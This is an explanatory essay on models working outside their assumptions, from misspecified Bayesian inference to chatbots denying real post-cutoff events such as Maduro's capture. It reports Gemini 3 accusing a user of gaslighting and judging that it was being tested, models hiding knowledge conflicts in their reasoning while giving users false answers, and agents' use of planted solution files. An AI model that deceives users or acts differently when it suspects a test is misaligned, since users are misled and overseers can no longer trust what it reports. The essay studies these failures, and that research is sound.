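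Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution. In the usual statement of his theorem, these are the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The set may contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk gave an example where the posterior never converges.

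A fair coin produces this behaviour in the two-hypothesis program, because 0.5 is equally far from 0.4 and 0.6. The odds are 1.5 raised to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 flips, a difference of 100 in either direction is ordinary, and it makes the odds about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 1. The program will usually be almost certain which way the coin is biased, but its answer will keep changing as flips accumulate.

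How much harm this does depends on what the program is used for. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.9. If the program only has to guess the next flip, it will guess heads every time, which is the best guess. But if it has to price a bet, it will price heads at 0.6 and lose money to anyone who has watched the coin. Gelman and Shalizi write that the effect of misspecification on the quantities a scientist cares about can range from "non-existent to profound".

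The closest hypothesis can also change with the program's own actions. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) finds that when learners' actions affect what they observe, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses that best fit the data from their mix of actions so far. For example, a car's model might use a single number for tyre grip on a wet road where grip actually falls with speed. At low speed the best-fitting number is high, so the car drives faster. The data it then collects favour a low number, so it slows down again. No value is right for both speeds, and the car may never settle on one.

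### When even the closest hypothesis loses

The posterior concentrates on the closest hypothesis only under further conditions. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version of this result for very flexible models, with conditions on the model's complexity and on how much prior probability lies near the closest hypothesis. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that giving some prior probability to every neighbourhood of that hypothesis isn't enough.

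Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a failure in regression, which fits a curve to points. They generated each point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, *x* was a random number between −1 and 1, and *y* was zero plus random noise. On tails, the point was exactly (0, 0). The best curve is therefore the flat line *y* = 0. The hypotheses were polynomial curves of increasing complexity, starting with flat lines, and each assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. That assumption was false because the points at (0, 0) had no noise.

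The flat line had substantial prior probability and was closest to the truth in KL divergence. Yet with 100 points, the posterior favoured wiggly curves that predicted new points badly. In the main experiments, which used many independent input variables instead of powers of *x*, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the sample grew. The points that caused these errors looked harmless because they lay exactly on the right line.

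Bayesian prediction averages over many hypotheses, and the average can behave unlike any of them. No single curve in the set can have low noise near zero and high noise elsewhere. A mixture of wiggly curves that all pass near (0, 0) can imitate this pattern, because the curves agree there and disagree further out. The mixture therefore assigns the data higher probability than the flat line does, even though its average curve is worse than the flat line.

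Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood, P(data | hypothesis), to a power η, which they call the learning rate. Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 means the data have no effect. In the polynomial example, their method for choosing η from the data picked about 0.4 and then predicted well. They note that further study is needed to find out whether similar failures occur in real-world data.

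Lowering the learning rate η makes the coin program less overconfident but cannot add the hypothesis it lacks, one near 0.9. With η = 0.5, the odds in favour of 0.6 after 18 heads fall from 657 to 1 to about 26 to 1.

### Checking the model from outside

The posterior compares the hypotheses only with each other, so it can't show whether any of them is good enough. To test that, Gelman and Shalizi recommend *posterior predictive checks*, in which the analyst simulates many datasets of the same size from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. For the coin, the analyst would simulate 20 flips 10,000 times and find 18 or more heads in only about 36 of the simulations. This is strong evidence against the model, and the analyst doesn't need an alternative hypothesis to see it.

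Gelman and his colleagues used such checks in research on voting in the United States. They first fitted a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state, but graphs of the survey data beside the fitted curves showed that the model fit poorly. When they let the effect vary by state, they learned that the gap in voting between rich and poor people is much greater in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, they tried to include ethnic groups, and that model failed too. They expanded it again, without ever calculating the probability that any of the models was true.

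One Bayesian repair is to give the coin program more hypotheses. If it allowed every probability of heads from 0 to 1 and started with all of them equally likely, its estimate after 18 heads would be about 0.86, which is reasonable. But the program would still assume that each flip is independent of the last, so a coin that landed heads twelve times in a row and then tails eight times would fall outside its hypotheses. A check that only counts heads would miss this, because 12 heads in 20 flips is unremarkable. The analyst has to choose a statistic that would reveal the error, such as the longest run, and that requires some idea of what might be wrong.

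### Classifiers that must choose a label

The softmax formula creates the same problem in a neural network. Suppose an insect classifier has three labels and gives a photograph raw scores, or *logits*, of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the first label gets 54.6/58.3, or about 94%. Any photograph with these logits gets the same result, whether it shows a stonefly, a twig or a coffee cup.

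Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 94% for the first label. Even if low scores meant that the image resembled none of the insects, softmax would discard that information. The usual training procedure doesn't give the overall level of the scores a reliable meaning either, because it rewards the network only for the final probabilities. Some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs nevertheless use the raw scores.

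Softmax divides by a total to make its outputs add up to one, and Bayes' rule does the same when it divides by P(observation). If each logit is the logarithm of a hypothesis's prior times its likelihood, softmax is exactly Bayes' rule. In both cases, this rescaling makes sense only if the list of possibilities is complete.

### A catch-all hypothesis

In a discussion published in 1962, the statistician George Barnard argued against Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, that probabilities add up to one only if we take all possibilities into account, and that we can never list every hypothesis that might explain the data. The blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces his remarks.

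The obvious remedy is to add a *catch-all* hypothesis, "none of the above", and give it some prior probability. But Bayes' rule also needs the probability of the data under the catch-all, and "none of the above" does not predict any particular number of heads, so someone has to make up a prediction. The table shows the result after 18 heads in 20 flips if the catch-all has a prior of 1% and the hypotheses that the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6 split the rest equally.

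| What the catch-all assumes | Probability of exactly 18 heads | Probability of the catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| Every probability of heads is equally likely | 0.048 | 24% |
| The probability of heads is 0.9 | 0.285 | 65% |

With the same data and the same prior, the catch-all hypothesis can be either negligible or more likely than not. Gelman and Shalizi therefore argue that adding a catch-all is not a small technical fix. They cite Fitelson and Thomason's *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (2008) for the point that it can substantially change the posterior.

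*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) describes the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single prediction. This can make the conclusions vague. If the set contained just the three assumptions in the table, the probability of the catch-all after the flips would range from 0.1% to 65%, and a program would need a further rule to act on that range.

### Belief on the empty set

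Philippe Smets's *transferable belief model* (Smets 1990) spreads a total "belief mass" of one over sets of possibilities, so a doctor can give 0.7 to "flu or a cold" without dividing it between the two. *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets 1992) analyses what it means to give mass to the empty set, which contains none of the listed possibilities. One interpretation is that the truth is not on the list.

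In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, the listed causes of an illness are A, B and C. One doctor assigns a mass, or degree of belief, of 0.95 to A and 0.05 to B, and another assigns 0.95 to C and 0.05 to B. To combine their opinions, the model multiplies the masses pair by pair and assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common. The doctors overlap only on B, which gets 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The other 0.9975 goes to the empty set. The closed-world version discards that mass and rescales the rest, which makes B certain, as Bayes' rule also would, even though both doctors thought B unlikely.

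The large mass on the empty set is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the patient has an unlisted illness or one of the doctors is wrong. The mass also builds up when sources mostly agree. If ten sensors each give 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, the combined mass on A is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, and about 0.65 goes to the empty set, although every sensor favours A. A single source creates no conflict, so the method would not help a lone classifier that is 94% sure a twig is a stonefly.

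The warning can also get lost when the system has to make a decision, because the transferable belief model then converts the masses to ordinary probabilities, and the usual conversion excludes the empty set. In Zadeh's example, B then gets 100% again, so designers have to check the mass on the empty set before the conversion. Engineers still use the model. *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals* (Skau, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) is a practitioner's guide to it, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

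### Adding possibilities after a discovery

Once somebody has thought of the missing possibility, the program needs a rule for adding it. Bayes' rule can't do this, because each observation can only eliminate possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), proposes a rule for adding them.

One model starts with the actions a person could take and the consequences that could follow. A *state* specifies one consequence for every action, so two actions and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the person discovers a third consequence, the same two actions give 3² = 9 states, of which five are new. One example used to illustrate the model is Columbus, who could have considered reaching India or sinking on the way, but not finding an unknown continent.

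Another kind of discovery connects a known action with a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but had ruled out any link between them, which in Bayesian terms means they had given the link a probability of zero.

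In both cases, Karni and Vierø's rule lowers the probability of every old possibility by the same proportion and gives the difference to the new ones. Suppose someone suggests the hypothesis 0.9 to the coin program after the 20 flips, and its designers give it a probability of 10%, a figure the rule does not determine. The probability of the hypothesis 0.6 then drops from 99.8% to about 89.9%, and that of 0.4 shrinks by the same factor, so the odds between them remain 657 to 1.

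Keeping the old odds is reasonable unless the discovery bears on them. Suppose a hospital considers flu twice as likely as asthma because of last winter's records, and then learns about COVID-19. Some patients recorded as having flu may have had COVID-19, so the hospital should lower the odds of flu relative to asthma. A discovery can also rule out something people had thought possible, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to allow for this.

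It is also unclear how much credit a new hypothesis should get for old data. The 20 flips favour 0.9 over 0.6 by about 92 to 1, but somebody suggested 0.9 because of those flips. A hypothesis that predicts those 20 results in that exact order would fit even better, but would be useless for predicting the next flip. Wenmackers and Romeijn take each new hypothesis out of the catch-all and keep the odds between the old ones. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their method can lose ordinary Bayesian learning's guarantee that predictions eventually match those of the true hypothesis once it is in the set. An endless supply of false hypotheses tailored to past data can prevent this convergence. The paper's repair gives new hypotheses no credit for old data, so only new flips could count in favour of 0.9. This somewhat delays learning when the new hypothesis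 is true.

All these rules work only if someone first proposes the new possibility. Karni and Vierø (2016) modelled people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine, and who assign a probability to such a discovery and a value to its unknown result. A system built this way could be more cautious in unfamiliar situations, but that caution could not have shown the doctors in Panama that they needed to empty the bowls.

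## Language models facing facts that contradict their training

A language model can usually form the hypothesis it needs. It can write "the United States has captured the president of Venezuela" whether or not this has happened, and since softmax gives every word a probability above zero, the sentence has a prior above zero. The model has difficulty because it has also learned other explanations for surprising sentences, and those explanations were usually right in its training text.

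### Why the present looks wrong to a model

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its developers gave it no new training data. People keep using the model, with its weights unchanged, for months or years afterwards. One version of ChatGPT had a cutoff in September 2024 and was still in use sixteen months later, in January 2026.

Such a model did see text that treats 2026 as the present, but only in novels, forecasts, jokes or pages with the wrong date. A model that learned to treat such text as unreal would have made no mistakes on its training data. In 2026, newspapers start publishing text that looks the same, so the correct label changes from "fiction" to "fact", which is a semantic shift under the wider definitions given earlier. The model's estimate of the current date may even be earlier than its cutoff, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends and the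 training data therefore probably cover the final months thinly.

A user might paste in a news article about an event that the model could not have predicted from its training data. The article could be true, mistaken or satirical. The user could also have invented it as a trick, or a developer could have invented it to test the model.

More search results can help a model tell a true story from a rumour, but not from a test. Suppose each outlet is five times as likely to carry a story if it is true as if it is a rumour. Ten independent articles then multiply the odds of truth over rumour by 5<sup>10</sup>, or almost ten million. The real figure would be lower because outlets copy each other. But a tester who can invent one article can invent ten, so the same articles don't change the odds that the story is true rather than part of a test. If a model initially treats a test as the more likely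 explanation, search results alone may never change that.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release (Storyboard18, *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, 2025). Its training data ran only through 2024, and at first it had no internet connection (Digital Watch, *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*). Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025 and tried to prove it, but he wrote on X that it "refused to believe me that it is 2025" (The Hans India, *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*). Its replies accused him of trickery and gaslighting. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised.

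The model's first response was partly reasonable, because all the evidence Karpathy offered came from him, and someone who wanted to fool the model could have supplied the same things. Search gave it pages he had not written. But the model should have needed hardly any proof of the year. Developers take time to test and release a model after its training data end, so a model with data through 2024 that receives a question from a user should expect the year to be 2025 or later before it looks at any evidence.

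Even with search, a model may treat accurate information as suspect when it contradicts its training. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, from about February 2026, reproduces parts of the reasoning text that Gemini 3 Pro generated before answering questions with search switched on. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But its reasoning had treated the search results as suspect because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president, which it wrote "screams alternate reality or satire". When asked which language models were at the frontier, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional, though both were real.

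Another question was about Vance hosting an episode of a show from the White House. In its reasoning, the model called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that it was probably in a test. It also counted the date stated in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as evidence of a test. This follows the pattern in the calculation above, since a tester would state a date too.

The blogger found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but took extra time and computation to do so. In dependable computing terms, the false belief is an error that usually doesn't become a failure, though it could. In one excerpt, the model was asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far and assumed the user wanted a "future forecast" framed as "current news". If it then reported that a scheduled event had happened when the organisers had cancelled it, the user would be misinformed.

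A blogger chose these excerpts from one model's output, so they can't show how common the problem is, though the blogger called it the error they saw most often with Gemini. A chatbot should mostly give the same answer whether it thinks a situation is real or a test. The problem matters more for a system that sends emails or deletes files, because an action that is harmless in a test may do damage on a real computer.

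### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, quotes ChatGPT's answer: "That didn’t happen." ChatGPT added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela and that Maduro had not been captured. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered that credible reporting did not support the user's premise and that any such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

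Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models whom WIRED consulted for its article, adds in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. He also quotes more of ChatGPT's reply, which attributed the "confusion" to sensational headlines and social media.

Perplexity's statement that Maduro was president "as of late 2025" was literally accurate. Perplexity erred by concluding that there was no capture because its information didn't include one. This is the closed-world assumption applied to a record that stops at a certain date.

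WIRED described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff. CJR disagreed. On 5 January the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, CJR's research partner at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concluded that the fault lay in how the system determines when to search. Searching takes time and computing power, so these products search for only some questions, and the companies do not disclose how those are selected. A Perplexity spokesman told WIRED that his company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted fewer resources to it.

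The retest is weaker evidence for inconsistent decisions than CJR suggests, because OpenAI may have changed something between the tests. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing from WIRED and thought the company had already patched the problem. Either way, ChatGPT had failed to fetch correct information that was available online. CJR called this a product defect, because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will search when a question calls for it. This fits the earlier distinction between specification and function, since the product did not do what OpenAI had said it was for, even though the weights did all that anyone could expect of weights from 2024.

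Marcus argues that the cause lies deeper, in pure language models themselves, which correlate words and lack "stable, revisable world models". He therefore expects companies to keep patching such errors one at a time. The test cannot show which account is right, because a better rule for when to search would have prevented these denials even if the weights have the flaw Marcus describes.

### Why a model should not believe everything

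The morning of Maduro's capture also shows why a model needs some scepticism. Pictures of him in custody went viral before the US government had released any. One, which looked like a photograph of a television screen, showed him between two agents of the Drug Enforcement Administration. Others showed him on an airfield. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that fact-checkers at the European Broadcasting Union detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image tools add to their output, in a clearer copy of the first picture and in every picture of an airfield slideshow.

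The fabrications continued after the White House published a real photograph. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact traced one picture of Maduro flanked by soldiers to a man who said he had made it with AI. One post of it was shared 14,000 times. A video of Venezuelans weeping with joy, in which a flag vanishes after a man waves it, had 5.3 million views.

The capture was real and the pictures were fake, so a chatbot that accepted or rejected everything it found that day would have been partly wrong. It could not have separated the claims by how surprising they sounded, since a picture of a captured president is hardly more surprising than the capture. Their sources were a better guide, because the American president had announced the capture and news organisations had reported it, while the pictures came from social media accounts with no known photographer. Before checking any of this,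 a model could still have answered honestly that its information ended in 2024 and that it could not tell.

### Following false documents

When a model's input contradicts what it learned in training, researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*. Most experiments use false inputs, so that researchers can check whether the model keeps a correct answer. The models usually follow the false input, which looks like the opposite of the Maduro case.

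Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, began with 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept the 86 that had a believable wrong answer and that all five models they tested answered correctly at least 80% of the time, which was good evidence that the models had learned the right answers. A language model then wrote documents supporting the wrong answers, in styles ranging from a social media post to a scientific article.

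In the first experiment, each model read an encyclopaedia-style document, answered a question and briefly justified its answer. The models chose the document's false answer in most cases, and only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. The same happened with an older question set, ConflictQA. The models rejected the false answer more often on a third set, FaithEval, whose false documents contradict common sense. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge most often.

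Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict between the document and their training considerably more often in their reasoning text than in the justification. Chat products often hide the reasoning, so if a model mentioned the conflict only there, a user would see only an answer that agreed with the document.

A second experiment placed the documents inside realistic requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse the riskier requests, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the work and correct the false claim. All five models flagged almost every document at the least plausible end of the scale, but only about a quarter at the most plausible end. The models supplied the plausibility ratings, and Luo and colleagues note that nobody has yet checked these ratings against expert judgment. If the pattern holds, models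 mainly warn users about errors they would have noticed anyway.

False documents also reach chatbots through search. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system looks up relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a language model to alter the retrieved text for 2,250 questions, for example by swapping names or adding a contradiction. Gemini-2.5-Flash then answered 63.0% of the questions correctly. In a harsher test, the text asserted a popular misconception, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and accuracy fell to 15.0%.

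Gemini-2.5-Flash would have answered fewer questions correctly if it had ignored the altered passages and relied on its memory. The passages still contained useful information, and without any retrieved text the model answered only 44.7% of the 2,250 questions correctly.

Models deny a true event in one setting and repeat false claims in another, and plausibility may explain both. An American raid that captures a foreign president sounds like fiction, whereas a false claim about child development written in the style of an encyclopaedia sounds like any other entry. If models judge claims largely by how ordinary they sound, they will make both kinds of error. No experiment described here compares the two directly, and in the Maduro case the chatbots may have been given no document.

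### Telling the impossible from the improbable

A model would handle unfamiliar events better if it could distinguish impossible events from unlikely ones. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. They counted a model as correct if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. The table gives five endings for one of their sentences, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...".

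| Ending | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

The last two are impossible because only a living being can discover something. A guest could discover a cure, though that would be odd.

The researchers tested 35 models on 154 English sentence pairs for each comparison, and tested those trained on Mandarin on 57 Mandarin pairs. The models could generally tell typical events from impossible ones, such as a sentence ending in "doctor" from one ending in "stamp". The hardest comparison paired an unusual but possible ending unrelated to the topic, such as "guest", with an impossible but related one, such as "medication". Every model performed at or below chance, ranking the impossible sentence above the possible one at least half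 the time.

Larger models did no better. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and has copies saved throughout training, accuracy on this comparison never rose above chance. The larger models tended to get worse on it as training went on, though they generally improved on the other comparisons. Michaelov and colleagues infer that the models rely partly on whether a word fits the topic. This shortcut is sensible for ordinary text, where related words usually come next, but it fails for events that combine things people rarely mention together.

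The test was limited to base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and to one type of impossibility. The probability a model assigns to a sentence also isn't a judgement about it. A current chatbot would very likely answer correctly if asked whether medication can discover a cure. The result matters when nobody asks, because what the model has learned as normal then affects what it writes without any explicit check.

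### Planted answers that agents pass over

A language model can also fail to react to something unexpected that it has read. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) studied this in *agents*, language models that work on a task by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. The researchers planted the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it, then recorded whether the solution appeared in the agent's input and whether the agent opened, ran or otherwise referred to it in a command.

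The agents worked on three sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench contains command-line jobs such as processing data, and SWE-Bench Verified contains repairs to real software. In both, the solution was in a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. AppWorld contains everyday errands in simulated apps, and its help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of attempts in which the agent saw the solution, and the second is the share in which the agent used it.

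| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A, tuned on terminal tasks | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

The agents missed many easy successes. With the solutions in place, gpt-oss-120b completed 55.9% of Terminal-Bench attempts, up from 44.5% without them. On AppWorld, its score rose only from 40.5% to 43.1%. In the terms used earlier, this is an ignored novelty with high regret, because a better action was available and the agent had already read about it.

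Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "environmental curiosity", meaning that they don't recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. But an agent might also ignore a file containing the answer out of restraint. Such a file resembles a leaked exam paper, and a developer could reasonably train a model not to use it. The file could also be a trap. On this interpretation, the agents that ignored the solution behaved better than those that ran it.

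The researchers tested whether agents that left the solution unused were showing restraint. They used GLM-4.7 as a judge to classify these attempts, by gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7, based on what the agent wrote in the three turns after it saw the solution. The judge found no case in which the agent suspected a trap. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in 50.0% of these attempts, mentioned it without planning to look at it in 44.6%, and stated a preference for solving the task independently in 4.9%. On SWE-Bench, each model never mentioned it in more than 96% of these attempts. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's classifications by hand and found the evidence it cited correct.

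GLM-4.7 judged some of its own attempts, which is a problem, but the main weakness is that reasoning text may not include everything that influences a model. If training had made an aversion to leaked answers automatic, it might not appear in the text, and the judge would then classify restraint as failure to notice the answers.

Other controls don't depend on what the agents wrote. When researchers messaged gpt-oss-120b as it first saw the file, asking it to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task, its use of the file rose from 37% to 53%. The message gave no permission to use leaked answers, so restraint doesn't easily explain the rise. Among attempts in which the agent saw the file, more reasoning also increased use, from about 18% at the lowest reasoning setting to 46% at the highest. Deliberate avoidance should not weaken with more thought. Renaming the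 file "README.md", which agents routinely open, made no real difference.

Explicitly telling the agents to find and run the file raised its use to 95%. This shows that they were able to use it, but the result is consistent with both readings, because the instruction also removed any doubt about whether they were allowed to run it.

Together, the controls suggest that incuriosity explains most of these attempts. They are less convincing for AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b's use stayed near zero at every reasoning setting and the researchers did not try the message. Newer and stronger models may behave differently from these three.

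Giving gpt-oss-120b a dedicated program for editing files improved its performance on SWE-Bench but reduced how often it used the solution, from 17.4% to 11.3%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with such a tool start editing without looking around first. They think training may encourage this, because the output of each command in the example runs always fits the plan, so the agent learns to look for what it expects.

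*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current agents only vary how they sample from a fixed distribution. It proposes using "curiosity" only for systems that keep a predictive model of their surroundings, improve it as they act and use it to choose their next action. An agent that opens every file because its prompt tells it to would score well on the planted solutions without meeting this higher standard.

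### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest remedy is to state the current date in the prompt. The Gemini cases suggest that this is not enough, since Karpathy told the model the year and the blogger's prompt contained the full date. The model still has to work out what follows from the date. A reader commenting on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested training models on a document about their own situation, which would explain that their knowledge will be months out of date and that true search results will then look surprising. This would address how likely the model considers it that such results are true rather than part of a test, which more search results can't change. Nobody in the comments reports having tried it.

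Search settled the question for Karpathy and in the Tow Center's retest of ChatGPT. But if the model decides when to search, it may not search when its information is out of date, because it treats that information as current. Developers could avoid this with a fixed rule, such as requiring a search before the system denies any recent event. That rule would have prevented both denials of Maduro's capture if the search had worked.

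Search also returns false pages, so a model needs a way to handle conflicts between retrieved text and its own knowledge. Chen and colleagues compared several prompts on their altered passages. An instruction to use the retrieved text unless it conflicts with established facts raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%. A longer procedure raised it to 78.1%. In that procedure, the model states the answer the text implies and the answer from its own knowledge, compares the two, identifies the claim behind any conflict, checks that claim against established history or science, and then decides.

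Almost all of the longer procedure's advantage came from passages with swapped names or contradictions. For swapped names, accuracy was 58.4% with ordinary retrieval, 79.3% with the simple instruction and 88.0% with the longer procedure, and contradictions showed a similar pattern. For changes of time, the figures were 68.8%, 70.0% and 71.3%, which are too close to establish any gain. Three Claude models improved by only two to five percentage points over ordinary retrieval, though they started from a higher level. Gemini-2.5-Flash had written the altered passages it was tested on, which may have affected its results.

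The figures are also a limited guide to events after the cutoff, because the researchers had tampered with the text in all 2,250 cases, so suspicion improved a model's results. Checking claims against "established history" could make the Maduro error worse, because Maduro is still in office in the training data of a model with a 2024 cutoff. A better instruction would have the model first check whether the claim concerns something that could have changed since the cutoff. If it does, the model's memory is weak evidence against the claim.

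Developers could also train models to tell the user about a conflict. Luo and colleagues found that responses which flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, but they didn't test any training method. The correlation may arise because some conflicts are easier both to flag and to resist. Some responses flagged the conflict and adopted the false answer anyway, but even then the user at least knows there is something to check.

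There is indirect evidence that training can change whether a model names its sources. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make models treat a false statement in the prompt as their own knowledge, which would be useful for some safety tests. When the small model Qwen3-8B went along with such a statement, it almost always named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it acted on the statement without naming the source only 9% of the time. After training on documents about ten thousand invented facts, this rose to 86%.

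The trained model was less likely to present facts dated after its cutoff as its own knowledge, and continued to attribute them to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger attribute this to its having no earlier knowledge of those events. The experiment shows that training can greatly weaken a model's habit of naming its source. It does not show whether training can strengthen the habit in large models without causing many false alarms. Luo and colleagues' models occasionally reported conflicts even when the document supported the right answer.

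Training agents to react to what they find has not worked well so far. Engländer and colleagues tried selecting training runs that began with exploration, removing files and putting them back during a run, and inserting disruptive steps that the agent had to recover from. None of these methods made agents use planted solutions more often.

Prompts worked better. Compared with a basic prompt, telling gpt-oss-120b to investigate every file it found raised how often it used the planted solution on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. It also raised the success rate on ordinary tasks, without a planted solution, from 40.0% to 44.5%. The message asking the agent to consider its observations had a larger effect than any of the general prompts, but the researchers could time it only because they had planted the file. Adding an instruction to reflect after every step, which doesn't require knowing about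 the file, raised use only from 29% to 31%. In ordinary use, a system would need a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs in order to send the message at the right moment.

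## Detecting single inputs that lie outside the training data

A system can respond to an input's unfamiliarity only if some part of the system detects it. The simplest check estimates how closely each individual input resembles the training data. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* and have mostly studied it in image classifiers under semantic shift, where a picture shows something that isn't on the list of labels.

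### A score and a threshold

Nearly all detectors have the same form, which Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, write as a rule:

input *x* is familiar if S(*x*) ≥ λ, and novel otherwise

The formula S gives higher scores to more familiar inputs, and the detector flags any input that scores below a threshold λ. Developers often set λ by running the detector on familiar images that the classifier did not train on and choosing the value that 95% of them pass. This requires no novel images, which is useful because developers cannot collect examples of things they have not anticipated. With this threshold, the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar images, but the share of novel images it catches depends on S.

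The oldest of the common scores is the *maximum softmax probability*:

S(*x*) = the largest of the probabilities p(label *k* | *x*)

The idea is that a classifier should hesitate between labels when none of them fits. As the earlier examples showed, it often doesn't.

The *maximum logit* skips that step and uses the largest raw score:

S(*x*) = the largest of the logits

Suppose a classifier gives one photograph logits of 4, 1 and 0 and another photograph logits of 12, 9 and 8. The differences between the logits are the same, so softmax gives both photographs the same probabilities, with about 94% for the first label. The maximum logits are 4 and 12, so a threshold of 8 on the maximum logit rejects the first photograph and accepts the second.

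Real networks rarely produce such a tidy pair. Each logit is a weighted sum of *features*, the numbers in the layer below, each of which responds to some pattern in the image:

logit of label *k* = sum over features *j* of (weight of *j* for label *k*) × (strength of *j*)

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, found that in their networks each feature's weights added up to almost exactly zero across the labels. An image's logits therefore also add up to roughly zero, so the maximum logit measures how far the top label's logit is above the average. The top softmax probability depends mostly on how far that logit is above the next highest ones. For example, a familiar stonefly that looks like two of the three labels might get logits of 6, 6 and −12, while an unfamiliar twig gets 2, −1 and −1. The top softmax probability is 50% for the stonefly and 91% for the twig, which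 wrongly ranks the stonefly as more novel. The maximum logit is higher for the stonefly, so it ranks them correctly.

Other detectors ignore the labels and measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images. If *z*(*x*) is the list of feature strengths for image *x*, the *nearest-neighbour distance* is

A(*x*) = the smallest distance between *z*(*x*) and *z*(*x′*) over all training images *x′*

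A larger distance means a more novel image, so the score S is minus A. Averaging over the *k* nearest images makes the result less sensitive to one unusual training image. The *local outlier factor* also divides by how far those neighbours are from their own neighbours, because a gap that is normal in a sparse region is unusual in a dense one. The *Mahalanobis distance* compares the input with the average for each class instead of with single images. It also adjusts for how much each feature usually varies, so a large deviation in a variable feature can count for less than a small one in a stable feature.

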